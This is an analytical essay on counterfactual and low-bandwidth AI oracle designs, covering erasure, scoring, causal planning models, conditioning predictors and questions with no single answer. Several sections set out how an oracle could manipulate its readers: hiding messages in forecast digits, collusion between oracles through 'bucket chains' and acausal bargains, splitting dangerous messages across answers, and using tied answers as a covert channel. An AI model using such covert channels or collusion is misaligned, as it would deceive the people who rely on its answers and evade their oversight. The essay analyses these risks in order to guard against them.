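The planning world is a calculation inside the machine that starts from the current state s and uses L to project the future. It contains one deliberate inaccuracy: people see a blank screen, written a_blank, whatever answer the oracle selects. For simplicity, all questions are about the world two steps ahead. The term ques(s) stands for the question people are asking in state s, as a function that picks out the relevant fact from the future state s₂, such as whether the bank has failed. The term qual(a, p) is the quality of answer a as a prediction of that fact p. Written out, the oracle displays the answer a that maximises

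Σ L(s₁, s, a_blank) · L(s₂, s₁, a_blank) · qual(a, ques(s)(s₂)),

where the sum runs over all possible states s₁ and s₂.

The first two factors give the probability of each future, and the third gives the score in that future. The answer a appears only in the third factor because the model has no path from the answer to the future. If qual is the squared-error score, the best answer is the expected value of p under L when the screen is blank. In the bank example, this is 0.3 if L is accurate.

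Holtman uses causal models here as specifications for what a machine should compute, so the planning world does not have to be true and the oracle does not have to believe in it. One might object that a clever oracle would notice that people do read its answers, and would exploit this to score better. Holtman answers a similar objection to another of his designs, an agent whose planning world leaves out its stop button. He says the objection treats the planner and the real machine as the same agent, when only the planner has the reward function. The real machine just carries out the result of the calculation. This answers the objection for a machine built to the specification, but does not cover a trained system that had picked up other goals.

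Mistakes in L make the forecast less accurate, but they cannot restore the path. L always receives a_blank, so no answer can frighten the planning world's depositors, however badly L predicts their behaviour. The path would return only if the designers left another route open, for example by blanking the screen but still sending the selected answer to the planning world's newspapers.

A good L is hard to get because the oracle must predict what follows a blank screen, and its record contains no blank screens. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to a different question. If that answer revealed nothing about the present question, it should have had the same effect as a blank. This seems reasonable when one question is about a bank and the other is about rainfall, but less so when they are about two banks that lend to each other. Everitt, Carey and colleagues note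 a similar problem in their proposal to reward a recommender system according to a separate model of the user's original tastes. They warn that the model must not absorb the effect of earlier posts on those tastes. An L trained only on answers that people read can similarly absorb the effects of reading.

Learning the right causal structure would help. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), there is a strong case that a system needs a causal representation of the world to cope with conditions unlike those in its data. But the data may not determine which structure is right.

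### A wrong arrow

Suppose an analyst has published forecasts of bank failure for many years, always giving a probability of 0.5 in troubled months and 0.1 in calm ones. Half of the banks failed in the troubled months and a tenth in the calm ones. The oracle takes over the analyst's job and learns from this record, which two causal models fit equally well. In the first, trouble causes both the high forecasts and the extra failures, and publishing the forecasts does no harm. In the second, trouble causes only the high forecasts, which cause the extra failures by frightening depositors.

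| Month | Failures on record | Computed answer if trouble causes the extra failures | Computed answer if the forecast causes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Troubled | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Suppose the forecast is the real cause, but L has the arrow from trouble instead. In a troubled month the oracle computes 0.5 and displays it, depositors panic, and half the banks fail. The correct answer was 0.1, and displaying it would have prevented the panic. The oracle causes these failures even though it has no incentive to. The new data doesn't reveal the error, because banks keep failing at exactly the forecast rate.

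The reverse mistake corrects itself sooner. If trouble causes the failures but L attributes them to the forecast, the oracle displays 0.1 in a troubled month, half of the banks still fail, and the recorded failure rate soon conflicts with the model's prediction.

Real erasures would reveal either mistake. In ten troubled cases with the forecast hidden, the operators should see about five failures if trouble causes the failures and about one if the forecast does. With a 1% erasure rate and trouble in half of all cases, they would need about 2,000 questions to get ten such erasures.

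### Staging compared with computing

The main advantage of staged erasures is that they let operators observe the unread world directly. The oracle's reward depends on what actually happened when nobody read the answer, so an oracle that is wrong about depositors loses score and can learn from the mistake. But the operators must go without some answers, protect the random draw, the hidden answers and the scorer, and wait for outcomes. An erased answer about the climate in a hundred years would have to stay hidden for a hundred years before the scorer could mark it.

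With a computed erasure, the operators lose no answers, need no physical scorer and don't have to wait, because the planning world's future exists only in a calculation. The designers can check that the path is missing by inspecting the calculation, whereas a staged erasure depends on people keeping a secret every time. However, the computed answer is only as good as L, and for the hundred-year question hardly anything would show that L was wrong. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI Predictor also relies on a learned causal model to answer interventional questions.

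If a staged erasure leaks, the oracle may again have an incentive to manipulate people. A bad model in a computed erasure doesn't create that incentive, but it may make the oracle's answers badly wrong, which could be just as expensive for a bank regulator.

Designers could also combine the methods. Holtman describes staged erasures as a special kind of exploration, meaning actions that a learning system takes to gather data. Operators of a planning-world oracle could blank the screen at random a few times and add what follows to the record. They would not need to score the hidden answers, so there would be no automatic scorer to attack, and a single month of blank screens would improve L for every question about that month. They would still go without some answers, but they could blank the screen less often once further blanks stopped changing the model. Some counterfactual questions would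 remain open no matter how much data they collected.

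## Limits on the questions and on repeated use

The argument for erasure covers one oracle, one question and a scorer that can find out what happened. To use such a system regularly, operators must also choose questions whose answers the scorer can mark, plan for missing answers, and stop each answer from affecting the reward for the others.

### Questions that a machine can mark

After an erasure, the scorer must learn the outcome without help from anyone who has seen the answer. This is easy if the question is about a share price, which the scorer can look up whether or not anybody forecast it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the harder example of whether a medical treatment will work. Somebody has to try the treatment to find out, so the operators must commit to testing it even after an erasure. If they would drop the treatment instead, the oracle earns the same reward whatever it says, and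 the doctors who read its answers on other occasions have no reason to trust them. Armstrong had to remind entrants to his 2019 contest that a question must include an automated way of checking the answer.

Under this commitment, operators with 100 candidate treatments and a 1% erasure rate can expect to run only one trial and read the other 99 answers. But they must run that trial whatever they think of the treatment. If they go ahead only after encouraging early results, and the oracle gets no reward without a trial, its best answer is the chance of success given encouraging early results, which is too optimistic for a doctor who has no early results yet.

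Questions about which option to choose are harder still, because nobody observes how the rejected options would have turned out. Armstrong's example is a choice between research teams. The operators commit that, if the oracle's answer is erased, they will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare them. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival. If the scorer can mark the answer only when the oracle's choice is one of the two funded teams, then with 100 teams and a 1% erasure rate, the chance of a score is 0.01 × 0.02, or one in 5,000.

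Scores are scarce even for simple questions. N questions at an erasure rate of ε produce εN scored answers on average, and the chance of getting none is (1 − ε)^N.

| Erasure rate | Scored answers per 1,000 questions | Questions needed for a 95% chance of at least one score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 10 | 299 |
| 10% | 100 | 29 |

One score is weak evidence of whether an oracle's probabilities are right. To check that banks given a 0.3 probability of failure fail about 30% of the time, with a standard error of 0.05, the operators need 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² = 84 scored answers. At a 1% erasure rate, that takes 8,400 questions, or 23 years at one a day.

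Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions in one episode, with the reward

R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)).

When an episode contains 50 questions, one draw hides all 50 answers together. With a separate draw for each answer, the operators might hide the forecast for one bank and publish the forecast for its main lender, and the first bank's fate would then depend partly on a published forecast. Grouping the questions does not raise the share of answers that get a score, since the episode produces 50 scores 1% of the time and none otherwise. Those scores are also less informative than scores from 50 different months, because they all come from the same month.

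### Missing answers and second attempts

If an oracle's answer is erased, the people who needed it may hire an analyst, postpone a loan or take the silence as a warning. The oracle predicts what would happen if no one read its answer, so every forecast accounts for these reactions, including the forecasts that people do read. One commenter proposed insurance that would compensate clients for an erased answer. This might keep them from doing anything drastic, but the forecasts would then have to account for the payment too.

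Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid the most natural reaction, which is to ask again. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of a first and a second oracle's answers. The operators want to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle's reward depends only on E₁, so it reports E(F | E₁), which includes the effects of whatever people do after reading the second answer.

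In the bank example, suppose that regulators rescue the bank if they read a forecast of 0.2 or more, and that a rescue cuts the chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.1. After an erasure, the operators put the same question to a second oracle, which answers 0.3 because nobody will ask a third. They read this answer 99% of the time. The first oracle foresees all this and reports

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.102.

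When there is no erasure, the regulators read 0.102 and do nothing, so the bank's chance of failure stays at 0.3. The first oracle's forecast is the best possible for the episodes in which it earns reward, but the regulators do not carry out the rescue that the correct answer would have prompted.

A reader suggested telling the first oracle to assume that all later answers will be erased too. Armstrong replied that if the questioner keeps asking, the oracle is then predicting a world where she asks n times and never gets an answer. That world has a probability of εⁿ, where ε is the chance of erasure, so at a 1% erasure rate three attempts give one in a million. By then she is probably very frustrated and behaving accordingly. He thought it better to limit repeated questions. Telling the oracle to assume that it does not exist sounds simpler but has the same flaw, because people with an important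 question would probably build another oracle to answer it.

Reward must also stop at the end of the episode. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, note that a predictor with longer-term aims could manipulate the world so that people ask it easier questions. The incentive can be large. With the score 1 − (F − o)², an honest forecast earns 0.79 on average for a bank with a 0.3 chance of failing, but 0.91 for one with a 0.1 chance. Suppose an oracle also counts its reward for tomorrow's question, and a false answer today, if people read it, would lead them to ask about the safer bank tomorrow. A forecast that is wrong by d costs d² if today's answer is erased, and brings a gain of 0.12 if people read today's answer and tomorrow's is erased. At an erasure rate of ε, the falsehood pays whenever

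ε · d² < (1 − ε) · ε · 0.12.

The factor ε on each side cancels, so at a 1% rate the oracle gains overall from any error smaller than about 0.34. For example, it could answer 0.64 instead of 0.3.

Designers can easily create such a link between answers by accident. In one contest entry, a person would work out the correct answer after each erasure, with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle would be scored on how close it came to the person's answer. Another participant worried that the oracle would answer the smaller questions in ways that made the main answer easier to predict. The entrant considered giving a reward only when all the smaller answers were erased too, but then people would have to do all the work by hand, and with two smaller questions the oracle would get a reward once in a million episodes. He concluded that the original scheme was fine if the system's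 goal covered only the single answer it was giving. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the idea and Paul Christiano's critique of it each won $50.

### Short answers from a safe list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which does not use erasure. People read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens next. The designers restrict the oracle to a list L of answers that they judge harmless. In the release model, this removes e from the options. The shortest useful list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length K of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

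Anyone who estimates K is guessing how persuasive a system much cleverer than they are could be. The harm in an answer also depends on the question. Even a single word can do harm, such as a false "yes" to someone who asks whether a reactor is safe to restart.

In return, every answer can earn a score, so 100 questions yield 100 scores instead of one. For a question about which share will do best next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

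R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank of the chosen one at the end of the week. With five companies, the best choice earns 1, the second-best 0.75 and the worst 0. The operators can also follow the advice before they judge it. They could fund the research project that the oracle picks, fund another at random, and reward the oracle for how much better its own choice turns out, by whatever standard they like. The winning low-bandwidth entries in Armstrong's contest proposed using the oracle to predict crime and to criticise plans.

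Under this design, the oracle's answer can still affect the reward by changing the world. Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answers, so influence alone is no objection. The danger is that the oracle may choose the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer with the highest expected reward is the same whether the oracle announces an answer or stays silent. On such questions, a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one.

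For example, suppose the operators ask which of three banks will fail, and the oracle earns 1 if the bank it names does so.

| Bank | Chance of failure if the oracle is silent | Chance if named, with calm depositors | Chance if named, with nervous depositors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Small | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With calm depositors, the large bank is the best answer either way, so the question meets the condition. With nervous depositors, the oracle does best by naming the small bank, which would almost certainly have survived if the oracle had said nothing. Even in the calm case, meeting the condition does not make the answer harmless, because naming the large bank raises its chance of failure by five percentage points. To check the condition, the operators need to know how depositors will react, and they may not know this.

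Short answers can also combine into a longer message that is unsafe. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They are tempted to ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. The designers have approved each of the 32 possible 5-bit messages, but nobody has examined the 1,024 pairs, and one pair might form a message that leads its readers to release both oracles.

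If the operators can mark the first answer on its own, they can reward and terminate the first oracle before they run the second. The first oracle then has nothing to gain from completing a dangerous pair, and the second cannot complete it alone. If the operators can mark only the whole answer, both rewards are still undecided when people read the message, and each oracle gains by supplying its half. For example, if each oracle gives the position of one dial on a two-dial lock, the operators can test the first answer before asking for the second if each dial clicks at the right position, but not if the lock gives no sign until both dials are right.

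This collusion requires only ordinary reasoning. If the oracles answer in turn, the second sees the first half of the message and gets the most reward by completing it, and the first can predict that.

### Dangerous text in accurate predictions

According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best entries for the counterfactual oracle used it to speed up difficult human work. The oracle would predict what people would have produced if they had done the work themselves, such as the research papers they would have written by next year. A prediction like this contains a lot of text, and erasure does not limit the content of that text.

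If a hostile AI takes control of the research institute in the unread world before the year ends, an accurate prediction of the institute's papers will contain whatever the AI chose to publish. A person could also deliberately write something for the oracle to predict. The oracle has no motive to harm its readers in these cases. Erasure stops the answer from influencing the outcome that determines the reward, but it doesn't stop the unread world from influencing the answer.

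A hostile AI could also give the oracle a motive to manipulate readers, even if the question asks only for a number. Armstrong examined this problem after a contestant pointed it out. Suppose an oracle is asked on Tuesday to predict something that will happen on Thursday, and in the unread world a hostile AI takes over on Wednesday. The AI then controls the outcome and perhaps the scorer, so it can give the oracle a perfect score. It does so only if the hidden answer contains a message that would have persuaded readers to build the AI sooner. The oracle includes the message because it earns reward only in the unread world, where the AI is in charge, but the answer usually isn't erased, so people usually read the message.

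The oracle could hide the message after the sixth decimal place of a forecast, which would change the forecast by less than a millionth and lower the expected score by less than 10⁻¹². In the bank example, a perfect score is 0.21 higher than an honest one. The bargain therefore raises the oracle's expected score if the oracle assigns a probability of more than about one in 200 billion to such an AI arising in time and honoring the bargain. Rounding the forecast to two decimal places leaves only 101 possible answers, or less than 7 bits, which is almost no room for a message.

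For this to work, the oracle only has to follow its reward, but the AI needs an unusual motivation. It must be willing to give something up in the world it controls for the sake of a world where no erasure happened and where it may not exist yet.

Several oracles can extend the problem backwards in time. If the Tuesday oracle's message leads people to build the AI on Tuesday, then an oracle that answers on Monday about Wednesday also has the AI within its forecasting period and has the same reason to bring the AI forward to Monday. Armstrong called this a "bucket chain" and gave the contestant who found it $150. He pointed out that the chain can only hasten a hostile AI that would have arisen anyway, because otherwise there is no AI to make the first offer. The chain also requires forecasts with overlapping periods.

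He found ways to reduce the risk but no clean solution. If an erasure hid every oracle's answers for the whole forecasting period, no message from another oracle would reach people in the unread world. Operators could get a similar effect by using no oracles for N days after an N-day forecast is erased. Very short forecasts would leave an AI only minutes to take over. If no forecast spanned a certain date, the oracles before that date would be protected, unless an AI arose among them without help. Most of these measures require everyone who runs an oracle to cooperate, and people would be tempted to cheat because longer forecasts are more useful. None of the measures stops a hostile AI that arises on its own in the unread world from sending its message back one step.

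### Choosing the condition

An accurate prediction can be dangerous, so safety depends partly on which world the system predicts. Hubinger and colleagues study this for large language models, which they treat as predictors of the text that would appear on the internet or in front of some other "camera". A prompt acts as a condition on the prediction. When a user supplies the title and first lines of a research paper, the model predicts how the paper would continue if it existed.

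An impressive text is evidence about its author. An exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 must have come from great human players, while one in 2022 almost certainly came from a machine. Similarly, a predictor that has to continue a complete solution to a problem beyond human researchers may infer that an AI wrote it, possibly a hostile one. This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't very capable, because even a person doing their best to say what a malign superintelligence would say is a bad adviser.

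Hubinger and colleagues argue that a hostile AI that knew what condition people would use could arrange for the evidence to appear, so its chance of producing the required text is close to 1. If a is the probability that such an AI exists, and h is the probability that people would produce the text without one, Bayes' rule gives

P(hostile AI | text) = a / (a + h(1 − a)).

If a is one in a thousand, the probability that the hostile AI wrote the text is about 1% when people had a 10% chance of writing it, 50% when they had a one-in-a-thousand chance, and 91% when they had a one-in-ten-thousand chance. So once people's chance of writing the condition falls below the predictor's own estimate of a, the hostile AI is the more likely author.

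They consider many ways of keeping the prediction on human authors.

| Condition or restriction | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the near future | Leaves little time for anyone to build a hostile AI | A great advance in a short time is less likely to be human work |
| Specify a disaster that halts AI progress, such as a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive | Gives people time to do research without AI | A hostile AI that already exists could fake the evidence |
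| Train on old data and ask about the past | Goes back to a time when hostile AI was less likely | Discards useful data, and a model with newer data knows that the imagined events never happened |
| Specify that AI laboratories adopted a safer method | Makes any AI author more likely to be benign | Somebody must already know which method is safe |
| Ask the model which condition to use | Sets people an easier problem than the original one | The advice may itself be a prediction of an AI's text |
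| Divide the work among many short, separate runs | Keeps each condition fairly probable | The risks can accumulate over the runs, and one run's output cannot safely be the next one's input |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Teaches the model never to predict AI text | The filter might miss some, and an AI could get people to write for it |
| Accept only proofs that a machine can check | Limits what a hostile author can say | Few useful answers take this form, and the checker may have flaws |
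| Ask for nothing beyond human ability | Keeps people as the likeliest authors | Gives up the model's superhuman abilities |

The risk from separate runs depends on whether the uncertainty is in the model's predictions or only in its users' knowledge of them. If each run has an independent 1% chance of imitating a hostile AI, 100 runs have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. But if the model consistently predicts that hostile AIs are likely, or consistently predicts that they aren't, and users don't know which, then either all the runs imitate one or none do, and extra runs add no risk.

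Hubinger and colleagues also consider the counterfactual oracle's condition that nobody reads the output. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so if the model observes them doing so, it may infer that something strange has happened, such as an AI takeover. The researchers prefer that people publicly commit to ignoring the output whenever a truly random number generator gives a certain result, so that the model can attribute the unread output to chance. The model may still treat tampering with the generator as a possible explanation, and other predictors in the imagined world may anticipate the model's answer and act on it. The researchers remain pessimistic about this condition and think it is probably necessary to specify a world with no powerful AI at all.

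These difficulties arise partly because a language model receives its condition as an observation. Holtman's planning model sets the blank screen by intervention, so the blank screen is not evidence of a takeover. With a good enough causal model, designers could set "no AI exists" directly and predict what follows. They could not do the same with "somebody has solved the problem", because the solution is what they want to learn. If the model started from ordinary circumstances instead, it would usually predict that the researchers fail.

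### Oracles that reason alike

Several oracles might also work together without exchanging messages. LessWrong's entry on *acausal trade* describes how two agents that cannot communicate could each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. The idea comes from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who considers only what a choice causes will defect, but one who expects an identical player to reason the same way may cooperate, because then their choices will match.

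Two counterfactual oracles with separate erasure draws could be in this position. Suppose each can give an honest answer or a manipulative one that would lead its readers to build an AI that rewards the other oracle. An oracle gains nothing from its own message, since it earns no reward when people read it. But when its own answer is erased, people usually read the other's. Suppose that a manipulative answer costs 0.05 in accuracy, that the AI pays a full reward of 1, and that each draw has a 1% chance of erasure. An oracle's expected score in the episodes where its own answer is erased is then:

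| This oracle's answer | The other is honest | The other is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.79 | 0.9979 |
| Manipulative | 0.74 | 0.9974 |

Honesty is the better choice in both columns, so an oracle that considers only what its choice causes will be honest. But two oracles that expect to make the same choice will compare 0.79 with 0.9974 and manipulate their readers.

One reply is to build oracles that reason only about causes. This works if all oracles reason that way, but operators can't guarantee that oracles built by other people do. Armstrong showed that a single oracle that doesn't may be enough to defeat this safeguard. Suppose the AI rewards an oracle only if it did its part, and otherwise makes it score zero. If the single oracle has visibly committed to the manipulative answer, an oracle that reasons only about causes expects a score of 0.0079 for honesty and 0.9974 for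 manipulation, so it has a purely causal reason to manipulate too.

Armstrong then proposed an oracle that reasons in two stages. It first assumes that it and any copies of it will give a default answer, such as the honest one, and works out how everyone else would respond. It then treats those responses as fixed and chooses its best answer. If there are two oracles, the second gains nothing by manipulating readers to help a first that stays honest, so the first expects honesty and is honest too. Armstrong acknowledged that the oracle can be wrong about how others will behave, and that a rival can pretend its manipulative answer was inevitable. He also acknowledged that the oracle would want to replace itself with one that reasoned differently, so its designers would have to prevent that.

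A simpler option is a shared erasure draw, which hides either every oracle's answer or none. No oracle then earns reward while people are reading another's message. Every entry in the top row of the table becomes 0.79 and every entry in the bottom row becomes 0.74, so neither oracle gains from the bargain, however it reasons. A shared draw also prevents a milder failure that doesn't require collusion. With separate draws, an oracle learns from outcomes that other oracles' published forecasts have influenced, so it no longer predicts what would happen if nobody read any forecasts.

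The oracles must also believe that the draw is shared. An oracle that suspects another is running on a separate draw may still try to make a deal with it, and it may be wrong about the other oracle and mislead its readers without gaining anything. Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar concern about predicting the past, because a model may expect similar models to make similar predictions even in a world where it does not exist.

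Nobody has shown that a real system reasons this way. The argument also requires that the oracles model one another well, and that a message lead people to build an AI that takes over and rewards them before the episode ends. But Armstrong and O'Rourke chose to assume the worst about an oracle's abilities, and on that assumption their safety argument for a single oracle does not extend to two oracles with separate draws.

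## Questions that have no single correct answer

The safety arguments for these oracles rely on each question having one best answer. In the bank example, the best answer is a forecast of 0.3, and an oracle that gives any other number loses some expected reward. The question, the data and the scoring rule can fail to determine one answer in four ways. Several answers may earn the same score. The question may have a premise that the data rule out. It may be about a counterfactual that no amount of data could settle. Or its words may fit more than one thing in the world. In such cases an oracle still has to output something, and having no incentive to mislead does not determine what it outputs.

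### Ties

Suppose regulators ask an oracle for a plan to restructure a failing bank's debts. A program awards the plan 1 point if it meets a list of legal and financial rules and 0 if it does not. If 1,024 plans would pass, a reward-maximiser will output one of them, but the reward does not determine which. The choice can carry 10 bits, because 1,024 = 2¹⁰. That is twice as much as the designers were confident about in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of an answer divided between two oracles. The answers to 100 such questions can carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 140 characters of plain text. The plans may also differ in ways that matter more than a hidden message. One might sell the bank's best loans cheaply to a particular buyer, and another might rely on software with a flaw that the rules don't cover.

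The guarantee about incentives still holds when these plans tie, since the oracle earns 1 point for any of them. But a system with no incentive to steer its readers may still steer them. A manipulative forecast lowers the oracle's expected reward, so a competing motive would have to outweigh that loss. Choosing one tied plan over another doesn't change the reward, so even the faintest competing motive is enough to determine the choice. If the system has no such motive, the choice depends on an accident of its programming or training, such as the order in which its search reaches the plans.

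Coarse scoring can create ties in numerical forecasts too. Suppose a forecast earns 1 point if it is on the right side of 0.5 and nothing otherwise. For a bank with a 0.3 chance of failing, every forecast below 0.5 earns 0.7 points on average, so with two decimal places there are fifty equally good forecasts. Scoring by squared error removes this tie because any forecast other than 0.3 has a worse expected score. Plans don't lie on a numerical scale like this, so the designers must find another way to single one out.

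The people asking the question could put all possible plans in a fixed order and ask for the first that passes. Suppose each plan is a string of 40 bits, and a passing plan in position i scores 1 − 0.1 × i/2⁴⁰. A perfect maximiser then has exactly one best answer, and nobody needs to check whether an earlier plan would have passed. But if about 1,000 passing plans are spread evenly through the list, giving the second instead of the first lowers the score by only about 0.0001, so a slight preference for the second would still determine which one the system gives.

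In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) designed a procedure in which a system loses its whole reward if it departs from the order. He imagines an AI that wants to destroy human civilisation but cares even more about whether its operators reward or punish it. The operators want a proof of some theorem. A filter that let through any valid proof could also let through a threat encoded in the proof, so Christiano's filter reports only whether the AI supplied a valid one. It always reports after exactly ten minutes, because otherwise the AI could send a message through the timing.

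The operators work out the proof from these one-bit reports, using a new AI for each request. They ask for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until an AI succeeds. Next they ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0, or, if there is none, one that begins with 1, and continue digit by digit. This gives them the shortest proof the AIs could find and, among those of equal length, the first in alphabetical order. No AI can fake a success, because the filter checks the proof, and an AI that pretends to fail gets the punishment.

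Several commenters thought the AIs could still coordinate. Each could predict that the others would aim for some obvious target, such as the first proof that contains a harmful message, and pretend to find nothing earlier in the order. Christiano replied that no AI would accept the punishment for another's benefit. A commenter answered that an AI might commit itself to cooperating before looking for a proof, when it did not yet know whether it would be one of the losers. Christiano eventually added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

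The objection is serious for AIs that share an interest in getting a message out and treat their answers as one joint choice, like the oracles with separate erasure draws. It is much less serious for an oracle that gains nothing from any message, where a fixed order mainly keeps the plan from depending on accidents of programming.

Verifying that no earlier answer exists would be safer, but it is rarely practical. To show that a proof of n symbols is the shortest, a computer could try every shorter string, of which there are b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹ for an alphabet of b symbols. One commenter thought this would be completely impractical beyond about 2⁷⁰ strings. A computer that checked a million of the 40-bit plans a second would get through all of them in under two weeks, but regulators who could do that would not need the oracle to find a plan.

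If one of the 1,024 plans is harmful, a fair draw selects it about 0.1% of the time, while a system that prefers it could select it every time. The operators have to make the draw themselves, and they need the full list. An oracle that supplies the list can influence the result by leaving plans out. If it lists only the harmful plan and one other, a fair draw selects the harmful one half the time.

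Christiano found a way to choose a solution at random without a list of them. The operators add random conditions, each satisfied by about half of all possible solutions. With N solutions and k conditions, about N/2ᵏ solutions remain on average, so ten conditions would reduce 1,024 plans to an average of one. Exactly one plan remains about 37% of the time, and otherwise the operators can draw new conditions. Christiano estimates that extracting a proof of length one trillion would take about 80 questions, roughly 40 to find the length by repeated halving and 40 to find the right number of conditions. For the last question, the filter has to release the whole proof, which is safe only if the AI knows of just one proof that can pass. The earlier answers rely on the same incentive as before, so coordination would defeat this version too.

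A random draw also protects against people exploiting a fixed order. A consultant who knew that the oracle would return the first passing plan in alphabetical order could write one that began with "Aa". But neither method helps if most of the tied answers are harmful. Christiano gives the example of a world where almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity.

In that case the operators have to narrow the question. The regulators could require that the plan cost taxpayers as little as possible or keep most branches open. A requirement met by half of the remaining plans removes one bit of freedom, so ten such requirements could reduce 1,024 plans to one. Adding requirements can make the answer better as well as unique, unlike an arbitrary order or a draw. But it works only for differences that somebody has thought of, so the software flaw would remain. The regulators would do best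 to state every requirement they care about and then draw at random among the remaining plans.

Users can also narrow a question too far. If they ask what "the plan that meets all our requirements" would cost and no such plan exists, the question has a false premise.

### Impossible premises

If a question's premise X has probability zero given the data, then so does "X and Y", and the conditional probability P(Y | X) is 0/0. If a system is trained to find a number q such that q × P(X) = P(X and Y), the equation becomes q × 0 = 0, which every q satisfies.

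Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the training objective of their Scientist AI has a single solution, so more computing power brings its answers closer to the correct probabilities. This guarantee does not cover questions whose premise has probability zero, because they have no correct probability to approach. They compare this to the principle in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. The exception worries them because a hidden goal-directed process inside the system could choose whichever number served its goal, with no penalty in training.

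Counterfactual questions are especially likely to have no single correct answer. Suppose the data record that regulators read the forecast of 3 March and then rescued the bank. Somebody asks how likely the bank was to fail, given that nobody read the forecast. The data rule out that premise, so 0.01 and 0.99 both satisfy the training objective. A question about next month's forecast usually avoids this problem, because the data contain no record of anybody reading it.

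Bengio and colleagues want to use questions of this kind, for instance by having the system assume that people delete its output immediately or take some agreed precaution. They note that the assumption need only be consistent, not true. To manage the risk that the assumption contradicts the training data, they propose running a second instance of the Scientist AI, which assesses whether revealing the first instance's answer might cause harm or violate ethical constraints but does not change that answer.

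The second instance has to assume that people see a particular number, which is normally possible, so its own answer is well defined. This remedy protects people from harm, but it does not restore a correct answer to the first instance's question. Suppose the second instance foresees a run on the bank after any forecast of 0.5 or more, and the operators withhold those forecasts. The first instance can still output any number below 0.5, and none is more accurate than the others. A forecast of 0.02 might pass the check and give the regulators confidence that the data do not support.

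The same paper proposes a guardrail that rejects questions with impossible premises, and those with extremely improbable ones, especially where harm could result. Improbable premises are a problem because dividing by their very small probabilities magnifies errors. Suppose a premise has a probability of one in a million and the true conditional probability is 0.3, so the probability of both together is 0.0000003. A system that overestimates this by 0.0000005 will answer 0.8. If the premise had a probability of 0.5, the same error would change the answer by only 0.000001.

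Rejecting a question is the better solution when its premise is impossible, because no answer would be correct. Rejecting premises that are merely improbable has a drawback, because people often want an oracle to describe a world unlike their own. If the oracle rejected every premise with a probability below one in 100,000, it would reject even three erasures in a row at a 1% erasure rate, which have a probability of one in a million.

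An intervention avoids the division because a system can set X = x in its causal model even if X has never had that value, as with the blank screen in Holtman's planning world. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues likewise treat the release of a prediction as something set from outside. They also give every causal model a prior probability above zero, so no model is excluded in advance. An intervention always has an answer within a given model. But the answer to a previously undefined question may now depend on which model the system uses, because several models may fit the data and give different answers.

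### Counterfactuals that the data cannot settle

Some questions concern a case that has already happened, and for these an intervention is not enough. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the example of a student who went to a bar in Cowgate and waited 40 minutes. How long would the wait have been at Teviot? The actual wait is useful evidence, because it may mean that the bars were busy that evening. But a formula such as

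E(wait | do(Teviot), wait = 40)

uses one symbol for both waits. Read literally, it asks for the average wait at Teviot on occasions when the wait at Teviot is 40 minutes, which is 40. The two waits need separate symbols, just as a twin network needs two copies of the world. Separate symbols make the question meaningful, but they don't supply the missing observation, since the student could not wait at both bars at once.

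A randomised trial has the same limitation. Suppose half the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups, and the trial is so large that chance plays no part. Each patient is one of four kinds, depending on whether they would recover with the treatment and whether they would recover without it. Two very different models fit these results.

| Kind of patient | If treated | If untreated | Share if the treatment does nothing | Share if it cures half and harms half |
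|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | Recovers | Recovers | 50% | 0% |
| Helped | Recovers | Stays ill | 0% | 50% |
| Harmed | Stays ill | Recovers | 0% | 50% |
| Never recovers | Stays ill | Stays ill | 50% | 0% |

Two different models can predict that half the treated patients and half the untreated ones recover. In the first, the treatment does nothing. In the second, it cures the half who would not have recovered without it and prevents the other half from recovering. A treated patient who recovered would certainly have recovered without the treatment under the first model, but certainly not under the second. A larger trial would not show which model is right, because both predict the same recovery rates.

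The results do set limits. Write P(yₓ) for the probability that a patient recovers if treated and P(yₓ′) for the probability that a patient recovers if untreated. Let h be the share of patients who recover only if treated, and a the share who recover either way. The patients who would recover with treatment are of these two kinds, so h = P(yₓ) − a. Everybody who recovers either way also recovers if untreated, so a is at most P(yₓ′), and h is at least P(yₓ) − P(yₓ′). As a share, h also cannot be negative. At the other end, the patients counted in h all recover if treated and all stay ill if untreated, so h is at most P(yₓ) and at most 1 − P(yₓ′). Together these give

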